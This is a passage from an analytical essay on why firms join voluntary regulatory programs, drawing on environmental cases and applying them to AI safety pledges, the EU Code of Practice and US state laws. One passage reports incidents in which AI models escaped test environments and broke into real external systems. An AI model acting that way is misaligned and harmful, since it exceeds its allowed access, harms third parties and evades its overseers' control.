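Mexico provides a test with far more plants. Its environmental enforcement agency runs the Clean Industry program, in which a plant undergoes an audit, agrees to fix any problems found, and receives a certificate once it has fixed them. Until then, the agency holds off on penalties for those problems. In *Voluntary Environmental Regulation in Developing Countries* (2010), the economist Allen Blackman and four colleagues analyzed data on more than 100,000 facilities. They found that the threat of penalties drove participation, so the program attracted relatively dirty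 plants.

But although the threat led plants to join, they did not change much. Blackman and colleagues matched plants that had completed the program with similar plants that had never joined, and found that regulators did not later fine the graduates at a substantially lower rate. Fines are an imperfect measure of pollution, because regulators can fine only the plants they catch. But if inspectors trusted certified plants and visited them less, the graduates should have had fewer fines even without improving.

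In both countries, the stronger evidence is about firms that regulators were already watching or punishing. The evidence that firms join to prevent a new law is weaker, partly because researchers can't observe how likely managers think such a law is.

### A voluntary code with a law behind it

Unlike the program in the six-firm example, the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI doesn't prevent a law. The EU's AI Act applies to every company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, whether or not the company signs the code. A company that stays out therefore can't avoid regulation by free-riding on the companies that sign.

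According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, companies that sign the Code can follow it to show that they comply with the AI Act, with less paperwork and more legal certainty than by other methods. Companies that don't sign have the same obligations and must show some other way that they meet them. Two of the Code's three chapters, on transparency and copyright, are for all providers of general-purpose models. The third, on safety and security, is for the few companies whose models are advanced enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

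| Position in September 2026 | Companies |
|---|---|
| Signed in full, and also signed a White House, Seoul or Paris pledge (10) | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Cohere, Amazon, IBM, Mistral AI, Black Forest Labs, Domyn |
| Signed in full, other companies (11) | Aleph Alpha, AI Studio Delta, Almawave, Bria AI, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow, WRITER |
| Signed the safety chapter only | xAI |
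| Not on the list | Meta, Nvidia, Apple, DeepSeek and Alibaba, among others |

The list of signatories is shorter than it was at the start. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) counted 26 on August 1, 2025. All the companies it named, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM, OpenAI, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, were still on the list a year later.

Meta refused to sign the Code in July 2025. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainties for developers and went far beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety chapter. It said other parts of the Act and the Code would harm innovation, and objected in particular to the copyright provisions. It must therefore prove its compliance on copyright and transparency in some other way.

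Meta was among about 190 organizations that signed a separate EU code on labeling AI-generated content, according to *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026), an analysis on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网). The large Chinese model developers all stayed out. The analysis describes a dilemma for them, since signing might lead China to restrict exports of their model weights, while staying out means higher compliance costs in Europe and less say over the rules.

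Meta may have had another way to reduce its obligations. The Act excuses genuinely free and open models from some of the required documentation, and Constantin (2026) points out in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* that Meta's obligations for its new Muse Wonder model therefore depend on whether it publishes the weights. Meta had not decided by October. However, the exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk, so it may not help Meta much, since Meta says it has matched ChatGPT and Claude.

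#### What changed on August 2, 2026

The Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission had no power to enforce them until August 2, 2026. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, lists the new powers. The Commission's AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate a model, order a company to fix problems and impose fines. It has also opened complaint channels for the public, businesses that build on the models and whistleblowers. Models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (IDPC, 2025), a notice from Malta's data protection authority.

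The EU can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €100 billion in turnover, the maximum is €3 billion. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the EU can also fine a company for refusing a request for information.

No major holdout had signed the Code by early September 2026, five weeks after fines became possible. This suggests that fines may not be what persuades companies to sign, but five weeks is a short time, and most signatories had joined a year earlier, when they could already see the deadline coming. The deadline's effect is easier to see in what existing signatories did. Just before enforcement began, OpenAI published an account of how its safety work matched the Code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*).

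Signing does not exempt a company from regulatory scrutiny. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed in full, and by November the Commission was asking them for more details about security incidents involving their models, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). In December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

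The strength of the threat also depends on how well the Commission can check what companies tell it. Uuk describes an open letter to EU leaders from three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. They complain that the Act's most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, and they want the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations.

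### State laws, federal resistance and a summer of incidents

In the United States, states have done the most to turn voluntary promises into law. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents to the state. These companies had already promised at Seoul to publish such frameworks, but now California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025.

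A law like this makes it illegal for a company to break its own framework, which may lead companies to promise less or word their promises more vaguely. The effect may be small, though, because a $1 million penalty is trivial for companies of this size.

The federal government has resisted regulation. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. After the White House accord of September 2026, Duball reported that the country would stick with self-regulation for the major developers.

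Six developers signed the accord that September, when the wish to avoid a federal law should have given them little reason to sign. Lyon's explanation fits the accord fairly well, since a government that opposes binding rules may still want to show that it is doing something. The companies also had reasons to worry about more than what the current Congress might do.

One was a series of incidents in which AI models broke into real computer systems. In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from "a company blog post", as 高 reports. Anthropic then disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It explained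 in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

Incidents like these can make a law more likely to pass and legislators more willing to make it strict.

Politics moved in the same direction after the accord. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, partly because voters were concerned about AI and data centers, according to a *Financial Times* report that Uuk summarizes. The president can still veto a bill, but a company deciding whether to keep a promise for several years has to consider future presidents too.

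The executive branch can also put pressure on a company without a new law. In June 2026, the Trump administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's most advanced models, which briefly took one of them offline worldwide before the government lifted the restrictions, as 虎嗅网 recounts. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* that the administration was also pressing Meta that month to agree to voluntary reviews of its models, which Meta was the last major US developer to resist. After seeing the government restrict a rival, a company may decide to cooperate regardless of how likely legislation is.

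The timing is consistent with the threat of regulation having a strong effect, but it can't establish that it did. The incidents, the public alarm and the new pledges all came within a few months, and companies whose own models had just broken into other people's systems may have become more worried about safety itself.

### Why would a company ask for a law?

In the threat models, firms want to avoid regulation, yet some AI developers have asked for it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a law for frontier developers in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). It would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

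One explanation is that companies want their rivals to bear the same burdens, so that careful testing no longer puts them at a disadvantage. In the six-firm example, the four members would each save $30 million by free-riding, but they would also have reason to support a cheap law that made the other two contribute. The other explanation is that a company asks for a law to shape it. It might want rules that it already meets and its rivals don't, or a mild law now instead of a harsh one later. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, took this view of Amodei's plan, calling it "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026).

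Both explanations predict that a company will support rules close to its own practice, so Anthropic's support for such rules reveals little about its motives. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, which required a framework of the kind it already published. By October 2026 it had also given staff from METR, a nonprofit evaluator, employee-like access, so Amodei's proposal for evaluators inside companies would burden Anthropic less than a rival without such evaluators.

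Proposals that would burden the company making them are better evidence. Government power to block training and a mandatory wait before using a stronger model for research would most restrict the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic. This supports the equal-burdens explanation, but not conclusively, because a wait that applies to everyone also makes it harder for companies that are behind to overtake the leaders.

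Another test is whether a company that favors regulation in general supports an actual bill. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the US Senate in May 2023 that the government should consider licensing powerful models. In August 2024, OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of such models, and argued that the federal government should set the rules. There are good arguments for a single national standard, but a company that supports only a law unlikely to pass gets credit for wanting regulation without having to comply with it.

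Meta's conduct fits the second explanation better. It refused the EU Code, which other people had drafted, and held out against federal reviews. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) collects reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, then pitched the September accord to President Trump at a state dinner and drafted it. A company that writes a voluntary text can choose terms it is willing to accept, and may reduce the demand for something stricter.

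Studies of 33/50 help only a little here. Economists have suggested that a firm that can cut pollution cheaply might cut more than the law requires, to get regulators to impose the higher standard on its rivals. This should be most common among firms that do a lot of research and in industries with few competitors. Innes and Sam found that firms that spent heavily on research were more likely to join, but that the number of competitors made no clear difference. Research also makes it cheaper to cut pollution, so their result doesn't show that these firms wanted to burden their rivals.

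### Can a pledge be used against its signatories in court?

A voluntary practice can acquire legal force even if legislators pass no new law. Under US negligence law, someone who suffers harm can sue a company for failing to take reasonable care. Courts often decide what was reasonable by looking at what others in the industry do. If most developers test their models for dangerous abilities before release, a company that skipped the tests will find it harder to argue that they were unnecessary.

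The classic example is *The T.J. Hooper*, a case about tugboats. In 1928, two tugs lost coal barges in a storm off New Jersey. Neither tug had a working radio to pick up the weather warnings. The trial judge held the owner liable, partly because he found that almost all tugs carried radios by then. On appeal in 1932, Judge Learned Hand disagreed that radios were so common, but still held the owner liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. Common practice is therefore strong evidence of what reasonable care requires, but a company can follow it and still be negligent.

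A cautious company has less reason to stay out of a pledge than it might seem, because if other developers make testing normal, a court can hold it to the same standard even if it never signed. To avoid that, the company would have to persuade its competitors not to sign either.

Signing a safety commitment adds some legal risk, and a company that signs and then ignores its pledge may be in a worse legal position than one that never signed. A plaintiff can quote the company's own promise to show that it knew about a danger and how to address it. US courts often allow this kind of evidence, although they generally don't treat a company's internal rules as the legal standard, partly because that would punish companies for aiming higher than the law requires. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, can also treat a broken public promise as deception.

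There is little evidence on whether these risks keep companies from signing. Innes and Sam looked at the opposite possibility, that firms join a program to protect themselves from lawsuits. They found no clear difference in joining between states where polluters are liable even if they were careful and states where a victim must prove negligence. Among AI developers, Meta came closest to refusing on legal grounds when it complained of "legal uncertainties", but that complaint concerned a code tied to EU law. Meta signed the White House commitments, the Seoul commitments and the 2026 accord, all of which a US plaintiff could try to cite.

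Legal risk probably affects how companies word a pledge more than whether they sign it. A plaintiff can do much less with a promise to test "as appropriate" than with a promise to run a named test before every release. The White House called the 2026 accord "morally binding", which implies that signatories have no legal duty to keep it, but that wording would not stop a judge from admitting the accord as evidence of what a careful developer does.

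## Do recognition and graduated tiers draw firms in?

Sponsors can also attract firms with three main kinds of reward. Public recognition includes logos, awards and lists of members. Regulatory relief means fewer inspections or less paperwork. Technical help includes training and advice from the sponsor's own experts.

Firms want different rewards, and recognition should matter most to those whose customers can see it. Energy Star, the US label for energy-efficient products, had more than 16,000 participating businesses when Coglianese and Nash (2016) reviewed the research on voluntary programs in *Motivating Without Mandates*, a number few other programs approach.

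Regulatory relief should appeal most to firms that regulators watch closely. Mexico's Clean Industry program gave each plant that completed it two years without inspections, and it drew in plants with a history of fines.

Technical help is most useful to firms with little expertise. In one program of standards and training for Latin American tourism businesses, those with starting scores in the lowest third improved most and those in the highest third improved least. Some of that gap would appear in any program, because weak businesses have more room to improve and unusually low scores tend to be followed by higher ones.

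### Performance Track

The EPA offered all three rewards in its National Environmental Performance Track, which it launched in 2000 and called its "flagship" voluntary program. *Performance Track's Postmortem* (Coglianese and Nash, 2014) gives the fullest account of how the program worked and why it ended.

Individual facilities joined, rather than whole companies. Each needed an environmental management system, a set of procedures for tracking and reducing the harm a site does. From 2004 an independent auditor had to check the system. A facility could have no environmental crimes in the past five years and no significant civil violations in the past three. It also had to show two past improvements, promise progress in four areas beyond what the law required, and keep its neighbors informed.

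The application form was 29 pages long, but the EPA never defined how ambitious the promises had to be. It also admitted facilities without visiting them. Over the program's life, it admitted 783 facilities and made about 250 visits.

Members of the EPA's Performance Track program could fly its flag and use its logo, and the agency wrote to elected officials to praise them. They could meet senior officials and swap advice with other members. They could also file some reports less often and store hazardous waste for two or three times the usual period, and the EPA made them a low priority for routine inspections.

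The relief was hard to deliver. States handle most day-to-day regulation, and by September 2006 only fifteen had agreed to make members a low priority for state inspections. One obstacle was that the EPA judged state agencies partly by how many inspections they carried out. Coglianese and Nash report that in 2004 the EPA estimated members would save an average of only about $1,350 a year per facility from lighter monitoring and greater flexibility, which is very little for a factory with hundreds of workers.

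In a 2006 survey for the EPA, members ranked regulatory incentives last among twelve possible reasons for joining. In the 2004 survey, their most important reason was a friendly, collaborative relationship with the EPA and state agencies. Both answers make sense if members valued a regulator's goodwill more than any formal exemption. Managers told Coglianese and Nash that they could resolve any minor violation amicably because they had already built trust. *Calling all volunteers* (2020), a review of research on self-regulation, also describes firms seeking better relations with regulators in the hope of preferential treatment later.

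### How members differed from similar plants

To find out what set members apart, Coglianese and Nash paired five member plants with five non-members of similar size, in the same industries and with similar regulatory records. All ten had some kind of environmental management system, and nine had cut their toxic releases. Managers in both groups described much the same pressure from customers, neighbors and the law.

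The differences were inside the companies. Managers at member plants, which Coglianese and Nash call "extroverts", had bosses who liked voluntary programs, and they described membership as a kind of advertising. They often called joining an "easy decision" because they already did most of what the program required. Managers at the other plants wanted clear rules from the government and saw little point in its praise.

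Five pairs are too few to prove much, so the researchers also surveyed plants that had applied to the program and plants that never had. They asked them to rate the importance of various benefits of voluntary programs, with higher numbers meaning more important.

| Possible benefit | Applicants | Never applied |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition as a top performer | 4.19 | 3.58 |
| Help if there is a compliance problem | 3.88 | 3.96 |
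| Flexibility in managing environmental issues | 3.86 | 3.77 |
| Faster permits | 3.70 | 3.80 |
| Better employee morale | 3.50 | 3.00 |
| Less frequent reporting | 3.42 | 3.51 |
| Exemption from inspections | 3.23 | 3.22 |

Applicants and plants that never applied differed significantly only on recognition and morale. Plants that never applied wanted regulatory relief just as much as applicants did, and they rated several forms of it above recognition. A program that offered more relief might therefore have reached plants that Performance Track missed. However, only a third of the applicants and a fifth of the other plants answered the survey. Plants whose staff like dealing with outsiders were probably more likely to answer, so the true gap in how much the two groups value recognition may be wider.

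Applicants were also more likely to sell directly to consumers (23% against 10%) and to belong to another voluntary program (75% against 31%). They rated their own environmental performance higher, but other evidence didn't support the EPA's claim that members were top performers. The consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton found that members posed a slightly higher risk to public health than the average facility that reports toxic releases. The difference may partly reflect size, since applicants in the survey had more workers. The EPA never collected the data on non-members that it would have needed to rank facilities.

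### Why the EPA ended the program

Performance Track admitted 227 facilities in its first round and had 547 members when it ended. Five organizations accounted for 142 of them, including Johnson & Johnson with 36 facilities and the US Postal Service with 37.

Lisa Jackson, the EPA administrator under President Obama, announced the program's end in March 2009, explaining that it "was developed in a different era and may not speak to today's challenges." Coglianese and Nash think resources probably mattered too. Officials in the EPA's regulatory offices doubted that special benefits for so few plants were worth the staff time. Environmental groups had also argued that the entry rules were too weak to justify giving members any relief from the law.

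Members could keep their certificates "in recognition of past achievement", but they lost their inspection priority and their longer storage times. Firms that join a program for regulatory relief therefore risk having a new administration withdraw that relief.

### How tiers work

A sponsor with a single standard has to choose between having many members and setting demanding requirements. With several tiers, it can use an easier first level to admit firms that a demanding standard would exclude, then reward further effort with more recognition at higher levels.

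Eight US states had tiered programs similar to Performance Track when Coglianese and Nash wrote. In North Carolina, a facility could enter the first tier by setting environmental goals and promising to build a management system. In return it got recognition, help building the system, and a more experienced member as a mentor. The top tier required a mature system and "aggressive" goals, and its members could sit on a forum chaired by the head of the state agency. In 2011 the first tier had 97 members, while the middle and top tiers had little more than a dozen each. Virginia had 150 members in its easiest tier and 38 in its hardest, and Wisconsin had 82 in its easiest and six in its hardest.

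In 2004, the EPA added a Corporate Leaders level to Performance Track for companies with at least a quarter of their US operations, or 25 facilities, in the program or a state equivalent. Only four companies ever joined.

Coglianese and Nash take these numbers as a sign that the burden of joining matters more to firms than the reward. But a sponsor would also expect many members in the first tier and few in the top one if the first tier was working well, since many first-tier members might have refused to join a program that had only the top tier. The counts don't measure how many members could have reached a higher tier but settled for the easy one.

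That second possibility is central to *A Theory of Multi-Tier Ecolabel Competition* (Fischer and Lyon, 2016), which models an industry where some firms can improve cheaply and others can't. Customers will pay more for greener products but rely on labels to identify them. An environmental group wants to design a label that produces the largest total improvement.

Suppose 40 low-cost firms would accept a standard of up to 10 points if it were the only label, while 60 high-cost firms would accept no more than 3. A single label at 10 points produces 400 points of improvement, all from the low-cost firms. If the group adds a second label at 3 points, the high-cost firms contribute 180. But the low-cost firms can now profit from the easier label, and they will abandon the harder one unless the group relaxes it. In the model, each point on the lower standard takes one point off the highest standard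 that low-cost firms will accept, so the harder label must fall from 10 points to 7. The low-cost firms then contribute 280 points, which brings the total to 460, compared with 400 under the single label.

Now suppose there are 60 low-cost firms and 40 high-cost ones, with the same limits. The single high bar produces 600 points, while the two tiers produce 540, with 420 from the low-cost firms and 120 from the high-cost ones. Adding the lower tier reduces the low-cost firms' contribution by more than the high-cost firms add.

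Tiers also fail when firms are too similar. If every firm would accept a standard of 6, adding the easier label would push the top standard down to 4, below the easier label's own standard. The group would do better with a single standard of 6. Tiers therefore work best when most firms find improvement expensive and a minority find it much cheaper.

The sponsor's aims also matter. Fischer and Lyon show that an industry association trying to maximize its members' profits deliberately keeps the bottom tier weak, because a good basic label would compete with the expensive top one. When an industry association and an environmental group offer rival tiered labels, the environment gets less protection than it would if the environmental group were the only sponsor.

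### Do firms climb the levels?

LEED, a rating system for green buildings run by the nonprofit US Green Building Council, provides unusually clear evidence on how firms respond to tiers. Builders earn points for features such as efficient heating, and the total determines whether a building is rated Certified, Silver, Gold or Platinum. In *Performance or Marketing Benefits?*, Matisoff, Noonan and Mazzolini (2014) analyzed 5,238 new buildings under a version of LEED with a maximum of 69 points.

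| Level | Points needed | Buildings one point short | Buildings exactly at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silver | 33 | 66 | 494 |
| Gold | 39 | 48 | 523 |
| Platinum | 52 | 1 | 65 |

The 39th point should save about as much energy or water as the 38th. Only the name of the award changes abruptly at 39, so the cluster of buildings there must come from builders who wanted the award. The researchers also checked 43 points, where no level begins, and found no similar jump.

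They then estimated how many buildings would have had each score without thresholds, by drawing a smooth curve through the scores far from any threshold. By this estimate, almost 19% of the buildings scored higher than they otherwise would have. The effect was slightly stronger for nonprofit owners than for businesses, perhaps because nonprofits need to impress donors.

The clustering of buildings at tier thresholds is good evidence that recognition motivates builders, but the extra effort was small. Matisoff and colleagues estimate that builders earned between 1,570 and 4,190 extra points in total, less than one point per building. Their estimate assumes that the extra buildings at each threshold moved up from lower scores. Some builders who would have reached 42 points may instead have stopped at 39, which was enough for Gold, and in those cases the tier reduced effort.

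Builders may care about more than the award, even though scores cluster at the thresholds. Many buildings scored well above one threshold and well short of the next, as they would if their owners had wanted the features themselves. In *For what it's worth*, Flowers, Matisoff and Noonan (2018) found that builders who upgraded to the highest levels were more likely to choose features that also brought them private gains. Wanting the award may have led them to make investments that pay off slowly.

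The LEED data cover only buildings that had already entered the program, so they show that tiers affect how hard members try, but they don't show whether tiers attract new ones.

Builders have a commercial reason to seek LEED certification. Bond and Devine found that LEED-certified apartment buildings charged about 8.9% more rent, though tenants may be paying partly for lower bills or a better building rather than for the label.

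Costa Rica's tourism ministry runs a program that rates hotels on their environmental performance. Joining it didn't bring hotels significantly higher prices or sales. Only hotels with higher environmental performance could charge more.

Later research also considered whether a hotel's community was certified. In *Price‐premium effects of business and community green certifications*, Rivera and Roeschmann (2019) studied all of the country's hotels and beach communities from 2001 to 2008, matching similar hotels to reduce selection bias. An earlier conference version by Roeschmann and Rivera reports about 3,500 yearly observations of hotels. Some beach communities had their own green certificate, the Blue Flag. Being in a certified community weakened the link between a better rating and a higher room price for hotels with low or medium ratings, but strengthened it for hotels with superior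 ratings.

Guests at a certified beach may see little reason to pay extra for a hotel with a middling rating, since the whole place already looks green, while a superior hotel still stands out. If so, an average firm gains little from an award it shares with everyone around it, and a sponsor needs a top level that few firms reach.

### Levels, grades and chapters in AI

AI developers already receive some recognition, regulatory relief and technical help. Governments publish developers' names and invite their chief executives to summits. The EU's AI Act provides a form of regulatory relief, because the European Commission must consider a company's commitments under the Code of Practice when it sets a fine. Governments can also offer technical help. In 2025, Anthropic and the US National Nuclear Security Administration developed a filter to detect dangerous questions about nuclear weapons,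 a subject on which the agency has classified knowledge that no AI company could get by itself.

The clearest proposal for formal tiers is *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), in which Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, and colleagues define four "AI Assurance Levels" for outside audits. At the first level, auditors examine a company's systems for a limited time. At the fourth, they monitor the company continuously and closely enough to detect attempts to deceive them. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a baseline for frontier developers in general and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

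These levels measure how thorough an audit is, not how safe a company is. A Platinum building has scored more points than a Silver one, but a developer with a third-level audit could be more dangerous than one with a first-level audit. The higher level would only give the public better grounds for believing what the auditors found. If a sponsor recognized companies for the level alone, a company could advertise a thorough audit with poor results, so the sponsor would need to publish the auditors' conclusions too.

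Fischer and Lyon's model suggests that tiers suit some groups of developers better than others. The few frontier companies have similar skills and plenty of money, so an easy first level might mainly give them an excuse to do less. The wider group that has signed AI pledges includes much smaller companies, for which a months-long audit would be a heavy burden. A low first level could bring in firms from this group that would otherwise stay out. Brundage and colleagues partly avoid the problem by recommending a higher level for the most advanced developers instead of letting each company choose. But as long as audits are voluntary, a leading developer can still settle for the first level.

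#### Scorecards

Public scorecards give developers a kind of unofficial recognition. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, publishes an AI Safety Index with letter grades. A company can't avoid a grade by declining to join, so scorecards reach firms that no pledge has attracted. But they may offer too little to the firms that do best, since no company got more than a C+ in the 2025 editions and few would advertise that grade.

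There is some evidence that developers respond to scorecards. In October 2023, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford and other universities launched the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on 100 kinds of information they could disclose. The average score was 37. Six months later, the researchers invited companies to submit reports on the same 100 items, and the average rose to 58 across 14 developers. On average, developers disclosed information on almost 17 items that they had not made public before.

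That is a large response for a scorecard with no official standing. But the companies that agreed to take part were probably more open than those that refused. Disclosure is also easier than most safety work, so companies might respond much less to a scorecard that required them to delay a model.

#### Signing one chapter

The EU Code has no official tiers, but companies can sign it chapter by chapter, which creates something similar. xAI signed only the safety chapter and objected to the copyright rules. It probably would not have signed at all if companies had to accept the whole code.

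Partial signing differs from a normal tier because the chapters do not represent increasing levels of commitment. Companies in North Carolina's top tier have done more than those in the first, but a company that signs one chapter has simply picked the obligations it minds least. xAI picked the ones on severe risks, but another developer could sign on copyright and leave out safety. As of September 2026, no other company on the list had used the option.

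#### Does anyone reward the companies?

Nobody appears to have shown that a safety pledge, grade or certificate brings an AI developer more customers, better staff or cheaper capital. Companies still act as if customers care. Anthropic, Google Cloud and Amazon's cloud business advertise certificates under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI systems, mostly to business customers. The pattern resembles the demand for ISO 14001 certificates among manufacturers, but no one has published an estimate of how many sales the AI certificates have led to.

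The evidence on staff is anecdotal. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team on controlling highly capable AI, resigned in May 2024, complained that safety had taken second place to products, and joined Anthropic. But he was reacting to what he had seen inside OpenAI. Both companies had signed the White House commitments the year before, so signing couldn't help a researcher choose between them.

The EPA persuaded some social investment advisers to count Performance Track membership in their company ratings, but there is no public evidence that AI safety grades affect what investors will pay. A test like the one on LEED would need hundreds of companies with scores on either side of a threshold, but the Safety Index and the Transparency Index have each graded fewer than twenty.

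## Do strict requirements keep firms out?

A program's stringency is how much members must do beyond what they would do anyway. Raising it makes joining more expensive, but may also make joining more valuable, because regulators and customers have better reason to trust a firm that has met a hard standard. In Potoski and Prakash's club theory, a firm joins when the reputation it gains is worth at least what the rules cost. Stricter rules can therefore shrink or enlarge a program, depending on whether the cost or the value of joining rises faster.

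### Six firms and four standards

Suppose there are six AI developers, and one unit of safety effort costs the first firm 1, the second 2, and so on up to 6 for the sixth. The sponsor decides how many units each member must provide. Membership is worth the same to every firm, and a firm joins if it at least breaks even.

| Units required of each member | Value of membership | Firms that join | Total effort |
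|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| 3 | 12 | 4 | 12 |
| 5 | 12 | 2 | 10 |

When the program requires three units, complying costs the fourth firm 12. Membership is also worth 12, so the firm joins. The fifth firm stays out because complying would cost it 15. Raising the requirement to five units drives away two more firms without making membership more valuable, perhaps because the public can't tell a very strict program from a fairly strict one.

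Total effort is highest when the standard requires three units, even though a third of firms don't join. It is half as high when every firm joins. A government that judged a pledge by the number of signatories would choose the weakest of the four standards.

The firms wouldn't choose three units either. Only the first firm would gain more under a three-unit rule than under a two-unit rule. The third firm's gain would fall from 4 to 3 and the fourth's from 2 to 0, while the other three firms would do equally well under both. Two units would therefore beat each alternative in a vote. An industry that writes its own rules will tend to choose a weaker standard than the one that produces the most safety, even if every firm votes honestly and keeps its word.

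The table counts everything the members do, including what they would have done without a program. Suppose the first two firms would have made three units of effort each anyway. The three-unit program then adds only six units, all from the third and fourth firms. The two-unit program also adds six, from the third, fourth and fifth firms, so the stricter standard no longer has an advantage. This is likely, since the firms that find safety cheapest are the ones most likely to be working on it already.

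The table also treats every firm's effort as equally useful, but the sixth firm may be the most dangerous. Safety could be expensive for it because it has neglected the subject for years. If a unit of its effort prevented ten times as much harm as a unit of any other firm's, the weakest standard would do the most good, because it is the only one the sixth firm accepts. That standard would prevent as much harm as 15 units of effort from the other firms, compared with 12 under the three-unit rule.

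Finally, the example assumes that members do what they promised. If the firms expect nobody to check or enforce the requirements, all six will sign, however strict the requirements are.

### Programs that attract the worst performers

Without enforcement, a program can fill up with the firms it was supposed to exclude. The worst performers tend to join because they gain most from the program's good name, a problem called adverse selection. For example, a chemical company with a history of spills can use membership to reassure its neighbors or to argue in court that it followed accepted practice, while a company with a clean record has little need for it.

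Michael Lenox and Jennifer Nash, who study business and the environment, looked for this pattern in four trade association programs, using a sample of more than 4,000 US firms in the chemical, textile, and pulp and paper industries. According to Lenox's summary in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (2003), dirtier firms were more likely to join at least one of the programs, while cleaner firms were more likely to join another. The programs that avoided adverse selection had a history of expelling members who broke the rules, while the less successful programs did not.

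Responsible Care, the chemical manufacturers' program, is the best-documented case of adverse selection. Lenox and Andrew King had found in earlier research that a few large and relatively clean companies joined it, but that members were generally the dirtier firms. For the program's first decade, members monitored themselves and the association expelled nobody.

Nash, in *Industry Codes of Practice*, compares the rules of four trade associations in these industries as they stood around 2000.

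| Association | Code and year it began | Did members have to adopt it? | Checks and penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Chemistry Council | Responsible Care, 1989 | Yes | Optional review, which about half of members had undergone; no expulsions |
| National Association of Chemical Distributors | Responsible Distribution Process, 1991 | Yes | Compulsory review by outsiders; 12 memberships terminated |
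| American Forest & Paper Association | Sustainable Forestry Initiative, 1994 | Yes | Optional outside review; expulsion possible |
| American Textile Manufacturers Institute | Encouraging Environmental Excellence, 1992 | No, and about a third did | No system of outside review yet |

The two chemical codes had similar aims, but their wording differed in a way that affects enforcement. Under the manufacturers' code, companies had to take measures "appropriate to the risk level", and each company judged what was appropriate. Under the distributors' code, companies had to stop selling to customers whose practices were inconsistent with the code. An auditor can check whether a distributor stopped selling to a customer much more easily than whether a manufacturer's judgment was appropriate.

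The distributors' association also enforced its rules. It suspended several companies that missed the first self-assessment deadline in July 1992, and all of them later complied and rejoined. In 1995 it terminated the memberships of three companies that refused to send their environmental policies to an outside reviewer, and it terminated nine more after introducing compulsory on-site audits in 1998.

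A trade association needs a good reason to expel dues-paying members. The distributors' association had one because Responsible Care obliged its members' suppliers, the chemical manufacturers, to check distributors' practices. Distributors were tired of a separate audit by each supplier and preferred a single audit that every supplier would accept. In terms of the six-firm example, membership was worth so much to a distributor that the association could demand a lot and still keep most of its members.

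This history complicates the finding about expulsion. The power to expel may keep bad firms out, as Lenox proposes, but this is his speculation, and four programs are too few to rule out other explanations. An association whose members are already clean, or whose customers insist on high standards, can more easily expel the few that lag behind. Expulsion would then be partly a result of having good members.

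Weak rules can also keep firms out. Lenox describes "loners", companies that protect the environment on their own and decline to join the industry's program, Responsible Care. Some had their own management systems, which the program would have disrupted. Others may have feared for their reputations, since Responsible Care's members were on average dirtier than non-members. Each poor performer that a lax program admits makes membership less attractive to good performers, so a sponsor that lowers its standards to gain members can lose some of its best candidates.

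Expulsion has limits even when an association is willing to use it. US antitrust law prevents competitors from jointly boycotting a firm that refuses to take part, and a member facing punishment can resign. The chemical manufacturers' association denied having expelled anyone, but Nash mentions reports that some companies resigned when it pressed them to improve.

### Entry rules in government programs

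Government programs also differ widely in their entry requirements. According to Coglianese and Nash, a program's effectiveness depends on how many firms take part and the average effect on each. Stricter requirements can raise the average effect while reducing the number of participants.

| EPA program | What a participant had to do | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| Energy Star | Meet an efficiency standard, to use the product label | More than 16,000 businesses |
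| 33/50 | Make a promise, with or without a number | 1,294 companies |
| Performance Track | Have an audited management system and a clean legal record, show two past improvements and promise progress in four areas | 547 facilities when it ended |
| Performance Track's Corporate Leaders level | Have a quarter of its US operations, or 25 facilities, in the program or a state equivalent | 4 companies |

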